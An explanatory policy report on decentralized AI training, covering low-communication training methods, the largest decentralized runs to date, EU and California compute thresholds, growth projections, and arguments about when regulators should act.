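# When and how strongly to regulate decentralized AI training

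## What is decentralized training, and why does it matter for AI rules?

Decentralized training builds one artificial intelligence (AI) model on computers that belong to many different parties and communicate over the internet. Frontier companies, which build the largest and most capable models of the day, instead gather tens of thousands of specialised chips in one data center, or in a few that they control. Lawmakers in the European Union and California wrote their rules with these large developers in mind. A developer takes on legal duties if it trains a model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and officials can usually find such a developer because a data center of that size is hard to hide. If decentralized training grew large enough, it could produce a powerful model without such a data center, and perhaps without any one developer to hold responsible.

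### Training runs and compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns one text into another. A training run sets these numbers. The computers take a batch of text, have the model predict each next word, measure the error, and calculate the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce it. This list of directions is the gradient. The computers then update the parameters by shifting them all slightly, and start on the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that this took about 235,000 updates.

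Compute is the amount of calculation that a training run uses. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these steps performed per second. Hardware that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s (a one followed by eighteen zeros) needs about 116 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the amount that European law uses as a threshold. Compute matters because models tend to improve predictably as developers use more of it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

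Frontier developers put their chips in one place because the chips must constantly exchange data. Usually, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of every batch. The groups must combine their gradients before starting the next batch, or the copies drift apart. A gradient has one entry for each parameter, so for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each group must send about 21 trillion bits and receive as many in a single exchange. Epoch AI calculates that over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

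High-bandwidth cables inside a data center let devices exchange data fast enough for training, but such a site is hard to build and run. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *DiLoCo* that several thousand devices need power at the same site, and that each added device is one more that can fail and halt the run.

### Low-communication training

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method to loosen that requirement, and much of the later work builds on it. Each group of chips, called a worker, starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data. It trains alone for several hundred steps, then sends out only the difference between its new parameters and those it started with. The system averages the differences from all workers, applies the average to the shared model as one large step, and sends the updated model back to the workers for another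 round. Methods like this are called low-communication training.

In the main experiment of 2023, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps and exchanged results every 500 steps, or 128 times. The finished model scored 15.02 on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same compute and time gave 15.30. A run with eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when workers exchanged results every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. Epoch AI describes the result as a 500-fold reduction in communication for a small loss in performance.

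This demonstration used small models, with at most 400 million parameters, and in most of the runs the workers started from a model that had already gone through 24,000 steps of ordinary training. The efficiency loss also grows with the number of workers. Citing later measurements by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Its extrapolation, which it calls naive, gives a sixfold penalty at 10,000 workers. The method therefore makes decentralized training possible, but it still takes more compute than training in a data center.

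Developers reduce traffic further by compressing what they send. They can write each number with 8 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Prime Intellect, an American startup, used 8-bit numbers and synchronized every 100 steps to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on several continents. The machines computed on their own for about 38 minutes, then synchronized for 7. Pluralis Research splits the model itself among participants, so a machine with little memory can hold part of a model too big for it. Nous Research and Covenant AI run the other main projects. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousand times less compute than frontier runs.

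### One owner or many

A company that owns several data centers can use the same techniques to train one model across all of them, and writers often use one word for both cases. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, for example, is about giant companies and their private networks. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that policy needs two terms. They use "distributed training" when a central entity coordinates a run across distant sites, and "decentralised training" when a community supplies the computers and no central entity coordinates them. Since "distributed" also has an older technical meaning, any training on more than one chip, the plainer name for the corporate version is "multi-data-center training".

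Companies already routinely train models across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, and they expect the shortage of electricity to push more companies to do the same. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical case of 23 sites beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, drawing 10 gigawatts in total and linked by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get enough power for it.

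Splitting the run across 23 sites changes rather little for a regulator. Somebody still has to sign the power contracts, apply for the permits and lay the fiber, and one company still decides when the run starts and stops. That company has an address and revenue, so an authority can send it questions, fine it or order it to stop.

Decentralized training may leave regulators with no single party they could use to control it. Kryś and colleagues describe the form its developers are aiming for, a peer-to-peer network modelled on a blockchain. Anyone can join without permission, participants check each other's work with cryptographic proofs, and if one machine drops out, the rest reorganise and carry on. An order to any single participant would therefore achieve almost nothing.

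Full decentralization is the aim, but Kryś and colleagues note that no training protocol had achieved it when they wrote in 2025. They distinguish two kinds of central control that can remain in a network: a single server may combine the updates, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. The existing projects are also startups with investors, and the most prominent had raised about $145 million in venture capital between them, by the paper's count. A government that objected to INTELLECT-1 could have written to Prime Intellect. The legal difficulty therefore depends much more on how much of the coordination one party controls than on how many computers take part or how far apart they are.

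### Why governments count compute

Developers need three main things to train a model: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy easily. Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern because it is physical. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can count chips and keep them from particular users. The supply chain is also narrow, with only a handful of firms, and at some steps only one, designing the chips, making the machines that produce them and fabricating them. Nineteen people wrote the full report behind this summary, several of them OpenAI employees, and Heim and colleagues say that suspicion on that account is healthy. The physical facts are fairly easy to check independently, but the choice to concentrate on compute is more open to dispute.

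Compute is a rough proxy for risk, and it works best for the few general models trained with the most compute. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Some specialised models are also powerful but take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations.

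Decentralized training weakens some of these properties more than others. The chips still come from the same few manufacturers, and Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on them to remain relevant. Detection is affected most, because a run can be spread across many small sites, none of which looks unusual. Counting the total computation also becomes harder, because a network without a coordinator may have nobody keeping track of it, and a developer who wanted to avoid a rule could split the work among several cloud providers.

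### The thresholds in force

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The two that matter most here, one European and one Californian, were both in force in late 2026.

The EU AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This criterion is indicative, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows exceptions in both directions. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as having systemic risk. The consolidated text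 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, also lets the Commission designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also run evaluations that include adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses and routes to misuse), assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and maintain cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Developers who publish a model under an open licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk class. This matters for decentralized projects, which commonly intend to release their models openly.

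Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter in which several civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including claims about compute. An authority that cannot yet audit one large company's compute count is poorly placed to add up the compute of a thousand separate contributors to a decentralized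 training run.

California's law, Senate Bill 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. Anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". These developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

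The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it yearly, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025), which are capped at $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

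Both laws assume that someone is responsible for meeting their duties. In the EU this is the provider that places the model on the EU market, and in California it is the person who trained it. California's definitions do not address a model that many parties train jointly. Even if a volunteer network trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would not count as a large frontier developer if it had little or no revenue, so the main safety duties would not apply to it.

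### A question of timing

In its findings, the California legislature states that its law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It adds that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time," but it does not explain how to recognise that time.

Waiting until the need to act is obvious is risky, because laws are slow to change even when they provide for updates. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its 10^25 threshold when technological progress makes this necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of July still has the old number. California's Department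 of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but its role is only advisory.

Regulators can therefore act too early or too late. If they act before anyone knows what a dangerous decentralized run would look like, they may burden small developers without improving safety and write rules for a technology that then changes. If they act after a network without an operator is already training powerful models, there may be nobody left to apply the rules to. They can also make the rules too strict or too weak. A ban may be far more than a small experimental run warrants, while a duty to report may be useless against people who don't intend to report. Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences. Epoch AI warns that if training across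 thousands of ordinary computers becomes practical at that scale, regulators may have to scramble to catch up. Which view is the better guide depends first on how far behind decentralized training is and how quickly that is changing.

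## How far behind the frontier is decentralized training, and how fast is it growing?

The largest decentralized run with published details, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model in mid-2025. Decentralized runs grew much faster than frontier runs until 2025, but their growth appears to have slowed in 2026. A decentralized run could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2027 if the earlier pace returns, or in about 2028 if the slower pace continues. At the slower pace, decentralized training would never catch up with the frontier.

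### The largest runs so far

Pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict general text, takes about six operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the gradient takes about four more operations. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6×10^22 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. This estimate excludes post-training, the later phase that turns the model into a useful assistant.

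Covenant AI published its 72-billion-parameter model in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run and compares the model with two earlier decentralized ones on the same tests. One test, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | MMLU score |
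|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Approved only; up to 14 machines | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 2.9×10^23 | Approved only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 4.8×10^23 | Open; at least 70, about 17 at a time | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1×10^22 | Open; 330 machines, about 60 at a time | – |

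The compute figures for Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B come from the formula, while Pluralis Research measured its own. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience from its first run, before training had finished, so its score may understate what the finished model can do.

Anyone could contribute to Covenant-72B without approval, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which in practice meant a data-center server. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to its parameters, rounded to 2 bits each. This cut traffic more than 146-fold. Exchanging the updates took about 70 seconds at upload speeds of 110 megabits per second, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

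A program called the validator selected up to 20 peers whose work would count in each round. It applied a peer's changes to the model and measured how much they reduced the error on a small sample of text. A blockchain called Bittensor coordinated the peers, and the scheme rewarded them for useful work. An average of 17 peers counted per round, so roughly 135 chips contributed to the run at a time.

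The result compares well with those of models trained in data centers with similar compute. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6% on MMLU after training on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4×10^23 FLOP. LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, scored 65.5% with about 5.5×10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B did a little worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, since the data and training recipes differ, and better-filtered text may explain part of the result. Still, the comparisons are evidence against a large quality penalty from decentralized training at this scale. Covenant-72B does, however, only roughly match a model that Meta released almost three years earlier.

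Pluralis-8B is much smaller than Covenant-72B, but it was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training system, which is unrelated to the policy archive AGORA. For this run, the system split the model into seven consecutive stages, so no contributor had the complete weights. The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a data center with H100 chips, and its training error ended slightly above that of a comparable centralized run.

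Pluralis kept a good deal of control over the run. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and placed four more of its machines in each stage between them. A central service decided who could join, and only Pluralis machines averaged the updates. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized" in this respect. Pluralis admitted 208 of the 612 distinct clients that asked to join, because it allowed only about 60 machines in at once to keep training stable. This suggests that, at least for small consumer machines, the method limited the size of the run more than the supply of volunteers did.

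These are tiny amounts of compute for a large company. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier site such as Microsoft's data center in Atlanta can sustain about 3×10^20 FLOP/s in training. At that speed, it would take about 26 minutes to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and under two minutes for Pluralis-8B.

No decentralized pretraining run larger than the 72-billion-parameter model appears to have been published by December 2026. In July, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece enthusiastic about the technology, still treated that model as the record. It also said the Pluralis run used thousands of chips, though Pluralis counted only 330 contributor machines.

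### Why parameter counts mislead

The record that Fair Observer cites is for the number of parameters, which developers advertise more often than any other figure but which is a poor measure of progress. In March 2026, 0G Labs (2026), a company that builds a blockchain for AI, responded to the publicity around Covenant-72B by claiming that it had trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025.

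The experiment behind this claim was far from a full training run. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of an existing design for 4,000 steps on WikiText, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. It used 160 chips and imitated a slow network by capping the links between machines at 1 billion bits a second. This was reasonable for the paper's purpose, which was to compare methods of saving communication. Its method processed 3,728 tokens a second, 357 times as many as ordinary training did over the same slow links, so the factor of 357 that 0G Labs repeats is not a comparison with training in a data center. At that speed, processing the 1.1 trillion tokens of Covenant-72B would have taken more than nine years.

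The 107-billion-parameter model was also barely trained. After 4,000 steps, its loss was 4.20 (a perplexity of about 67), hardly better than the 4.27 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues trained in the same way. Pluralis-8B, with a twelfth as many parameters as the larger model, reached a loss of 2.41 (a perplexity of about 11), although on different text. In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun to retrain the large model in public and would release all its weights. Finishing that run with a normal amount of data would set a real record.

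Parameter counts can mislead for serious runs too. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. The model has many specialised parts and each token passes through only a few, so only 23 billion parameters process any one token, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The total compute is about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Applying the formula to all 535 billion parameters would overestimate the compute by a factor of more than 20.

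Marin publishes its code, data and results as it goes, but it is not decentralized because it trains on one set of machines. Its cluster of eleven rack-sized systems, with about 800 chips in total, is small by the standards of a frontier company, but it should deliver almost six times the compute of Covenant-72B in about three months.

A forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shows the same difficulty. In April 2025, Clark predicted in *Import AI 409* that there would be a decentralized run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. He had already forecast a 30-billion-parameter run by April 2025 and counted Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion, as confirmation. At the end of December, Epoch AI wrote that the 72-billion-parameter run was under way, and the finished model came out about three months later. The December forecast was therefore correct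 if a run is dated from its start, but narrowly missed if it is dated from its completion.

His forecasts of parameter counts were good, but parameter counts do not measure compute well. INTELLECT-2 was a post-training run on QwQ-32B, so the network did not perform the much larger computation that produced that model. Between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the number of parameters grew about sevenfold while the amount of training text stayed almost the same. Developers normally increase both when they scale up a model.

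### Did the growth continue in 2026?

Epoch AI measured a thousandfold gap between decentralized training runs and frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that decentralized runs grew by a factor of 600,000 between 2020 and December 2025, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs grew about five times a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

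The long-run average growth rate is high largely because the first runs were very small. Dividing the top of Epoch AI's range for the recent runs, 6×10^23 FLOP, by the 600,000-fold growth since 2020 gives about 10^18 FLOP in 2020, which one data-center chip today could perform in roughly an hour. Going from a demonstration to a small but serious run is easier than going from there to a large one, which requires far more hardware.

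The runs of 2026 fall well short of 20-fold annual growth. Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, released 15 months earlier, which is growth of only about fivefold a year. On the older trend, a run in March 2026 would have used about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B did. Measured against Epoch AI's range, there was no growth. Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest in both compute and model size, but by the formula it used only about 1.7 times the compute of Consilience 40B.

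If runs had kept growing 20-fold a year from 6×10^23 FLOP at the end of 2025, one of about 10^25 FLOP would have appeared by the end of 2026, but none did. A larger unpublished run could be in progress, and developers can jump several steps at once, so one good year would restore much of the trend. The available evidence fits fivefold growth better than 20-fold growth, though two or three runs are too few to establish the growth rate.

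A shortage of machines, rather than slow connections, seems to have held the runs back. Epoch AI calculated that INTELLECT-1's developers could train a model eight times larger by using fewer bits per number and sending only a quarter of the updates. Training text should grow in proportion to model size, so this would allow 64 times more compute. Overlapping communication with training could add another factor of four. Together, these changes would raise a run of 6×10^22 FLOP to about 1.5×10^25. Covenant AI used similar compression and achieved most of the increase in model size, but it had nowhere near enough machines to process eight times the text. Lidin and colleagues had to extend their training schedule because fewer peers took part than planned.

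### How large could decentralized runs become?

If machines are the scarce resource, the scale of decentralized training depends on how many a project could gather. To gauge this, Epoch AI looked at other cases in which many parties pooled their hardware.

Decentralized training could in principle draw on plenty of hardware. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined performance of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. The largest data centers each held the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. Some of the rest sits idle for long periods, but Epoch AI expects that decentralized projects could access only a fraction of it.

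Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project to date. Its participants lent their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s, and a network of that speed could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4 and other frontier models of its generation, and twice the EU threshold.

Bitcoin suggests a much higher limit on the size of decentralized training, because it pays its participants. Epoch AI values the machines and sites that run the Bitcoin network at about $30 billion. Spent on AI hardware, the same sum would buy a site drawing about one gigawatt, which could train a model with roughly 3×10^27 FLOP, still a frontier run at the end of 2025. The comparison covers only how much money people are willing to invest, because Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train AI models.

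The two cases suggest that unpaid volunteers could take decentralized training past the European threshold but not to California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that would need commercial incentives. Covenant AI already rewards its contributors. Pluralis hopes to give its contributors a lasting stake by designing the model so that nobody can extract its full weights from the network. It is unknown whether either scheme can attract billions of dollars of hardware.

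Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which with longer runs would allow 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It infers that fast growth could last three to six years. At the past pace of 20-fold a year, however, a network would reach even the 5,000-fold limit in less than three years. Catching the frontier at that pace would take about five years and end with a run of more than 10^30 FLOP, hundreds of times above the Bitcoin ceiling. Cheaper chips will raise that ceiling over time, but probably not hundreds of times. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that decentralized developers will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

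Epoch AI may also have overestimated the existing base. It put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, but the network's training details give an average of about 7×10^16 FLOP/s. In each step, each of the 17 peers processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so training on 1.1 trillion tokens needed about 165,000 steps. At 30 steps every 21 minutes, that takes about 80 days. The lower figure fits Epoch AI's own estimate better, because Folding@home's peak is about 35 times higher, near the bottom of the estimated range of 30 to 3,000. At the lower speed, the network that trained Covenant-72B was about 4,000 times slower than a frontier data center.

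### How many years to each threshold?

If decentralized training runs grow by a factor of g each year, they will reach a compute target in log(target ÷ start) ÷ log(g) years. A target of 10^25 FLOP is about 21 times Covenant-72B's 4.8×10^23 FLOP in March 2026. At 20-fold annual growth, reaching it would take log(21) ÷ log(20), or about one year.

Frontier training runs are growing too, so the gap shrinks only if decentralized runs grow faster. If decentralized runs grow 20-fold each year and frontier runs fivefold, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year. A 1,000-fold gap would then take about five years to close. Epoch AI's estimate of five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold.

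A decentralized project can match an older frontier model with less compute than that model used, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires. A thousand times the compute of Covenant-72B is about 5×10^26 FLOP, a reasonable stand-in for the compute of a mid-2025 frontier model. If the compute needed to match such a model falls threefold a year and decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year, the gap shrinks 60-fold each year.

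| Target | If runs grow 20x a year | If runs grow 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 1.0 years: early 2027 | 1.9 years: early 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 1.8 years: end of 2027 | 3.3 years: mid-2029 |
| Ability of a mid-2025 frontier model, with the required compute falling 3x a year | 1.7 years: late 2027 | 2.6 years: late 2028 |
| The current frontier, growing 5x a year | 5.0 years: 2031 | Never |

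The 20-fold column already looks optimistic. A run of 10^25 FLOP that finishes in early 2027 would have to be well under way by December 2026, and nobody appears to have announced one. Finishing such a run in 100 days would take about 290 peers like those that trained Covenant-72B, all contributing at once, whereas that run had 17. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 2,900 peers, or some 23,000 B200 chips.

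The older capability level, that of a mid-2025 frontier model, matters most for risk, and the growth rate affects its timing much less. Decentralized training would reach it less than a year later at fivefold growth than at 20-fold growth. By late 2028, the compute needed would have fallen to about 3×10^25 FLOP, so a decentralized model could match that level while staying below California's threshold, though it would exceed the European one. It is unclear whether that level would still be dangerous by then, when companies will have had models at least as capable for more than three years.

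### What the projections leave out

Training loses efficiency as participants are added. By Epoch AI's naive rule, the loss would be a factor of about 1.7 for 17 peers and about 3 for 290, so a 290-peer run with 21 times Covenant-72B's compute would have only about 12 times its effective training compute. The rule comes from a different training method, and Covenant-72B's test scores suggest that newer methods may lose less efficiency. Legal compute thresholds are based on the number of operations, regardless of how efficiently they are used, so an inefficient decentralized run would reach a threshold with a weaker model than a company would get from the same compute.

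The 63% efficiency of Pluralis-8B instead reflects time its chips spent idle or running slowly. This delays a run without adding to its operation count, because the chips perform no operations in the lost time.

Post-training could make decentralized models stronger than their compute suggests. In one common method, the model attempts many problems, the attempts are scored automatically, and the model's parameters are adjusted to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts takes most of the computation, and the machines that do it need little contact with each other and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 machines in this way, and that producing attempts used four times as much compute as the training itself. A network that starts from a strong model with open weights could skip pretraining, so the compute it used would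 be a poor measure of the resulting model's capabilities.

So far, though, decentralized projects have done little post-training at scale. The chat version of Covenant-72B was trained on only 14.8 billion more tokens. It scored 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 79.0% for the chat version of LLM360 K2. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor to INTELLECT-2 on centralized hardware.

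Data may become a constraint as runs grow. Under the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP would train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 18 trillion tokens. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, holds 15 trillion. Marin plans to use about 18 trillion, so a project can assemble that much, but the four decentralized runs have used at most 1.2 trillion.

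The greatest uncertainty is how much compute goes into training frontier models. Companies do not publish this for their leading closed models, and public estimates are lacking for those released in 2026. The 1,000-fold gap is measured against the frontier of 2025. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year after mid-2025, the gap was already about 3,000-fold when Covenant-72B came out, and decentralized training would take nearly six years to close it at its earlier pace of 20-fold growth a year.

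## What is the case for acting before the threat is large?

Although a thousandfold gap in compute suggests that governments have time, advocates of early action argue that a model far behind the frontier can still be dangerous, that some losses are permanent, that proof of harm may come too late, and that current rules may not reach dispersed training. These are good reasons to gather information and keep the ability to intervene. They support a ban only for someone who also thinks the risk from AI in general is very high.

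### Danger behind the frontier

The harm a model can do depends on its abilities, and a better model elsewhere does not make it safer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, cites the same threefold yearly fall in required compute that the earlier projections used. On that trend, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.7×10^23 three years later, less than Covenant-72B used. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut required compute 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

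Several AI developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If the developers were right to worry, decentralized training will become a concern as soon as it matches companies' 2025 models, a point the earlier projections put between late 2027 and late 2028.

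Those dates assume that decentralized developers benefit fully from better algorithms, and so far they seem not to have. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, scores about the same on MMLU as Llama 2 70B, which came out 32 months earlier. If the compute needed for that score had fallen threefold a year, Covenant-72B would have needed about 4.5×10^22 FLOP. It used roughly ten times as much, a gap equal to about two years of progress at that rate. A single test is weak evidence, but it suggests that the projected dates are too early.

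A stronger objection is that current decentralized projects add very little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad, but recommend judging it by its marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Someone who wants a capable model without safeguards can therefore download one, and has little reason to wait for a volunteer network to produce something weaker.

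This reply depends on companies continuing to publish the weights of strong models. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter much more if they stop, because it could then become a main route to models that nobody controls. Bengio and colleagues write that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even when each one seems to add an acceptable amount. A regulator using the marginal-risk test would therefore have to follow the release policies of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as closely as it follows the decentralized projects.

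### Losses that nobody can reverse

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but a determined user can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after publication, the remaining defences lie outside the model, such as better computer security.

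All open releases carry this risk, including those of large companies, but some forms of decentralized training make developers lose control of the model earlier. In a run like Covenant-72B, each participant trains a full copy of the model, so many parties hold the weights before anyone decides whether to publish them. Tests of the finished model then come too late to keep a dangerous one private, and its developers cannot release it in stages to larger groups. Pluralis-8B avoided this problem because no contributor held the complete weights.

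Developers can also take precautions that keep working after a model is published. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data protected a model against malicious retraining ten times as effectively as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. This makes publication less risky, but there is little evidence on how well such protections work against real attackers.

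The second loss is the ability to switch a model off. Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing weights does not by itself spread a powerful model widely. Running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, usually in data centers that most people cannot afford, so an authority can still approach the owners. If the participants in a network both trained and ran models for each other, there might be no such owner to approach. People who work on decentralized AI call this the "no off-switch" problem. It would be worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution to it.

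No such network exists yet. Each of the four runs described earlier had a company behind it, and Pluralis could have ended its run by switching off its own machines. It would be hard to justify banning today's projects over a loss of control that has not happened. However, the same facts favour settling the question early, while a company still runs the network and a government can require it to keep a way of stopping the run.

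The third concern is chips. Scher and colleagues argue that delay lets AI hardware spread, and that inspectors cannot check how an owner uses chips if they don't know where the chips are. They say the danger comes from the number of untracked chips, whatever their share of the total. Manufacturers will soon have made far more chips than now exist, so governments could start keeping records later and still cover most of the world's stock, but on this view the untracked chips would remain dangerous. The earlier figures support the argument, since a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 23,000 B200 chips, which is well under 1% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Losing track of chips matters less over time, because chips fail and newer ones outclass them, whereas published weights last indefinitely.

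Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. But a legislature can repeal a bad law, which is a reason to accept some risk of error in order to keep a way of intervening. This argument is weaker for a ban, because a research community that breaks up under a ban may not re-form after repeal.

### Proof that may come too late

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if abilities improved in a sudden leap. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say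 whether acting too early or waiting too long is worse.

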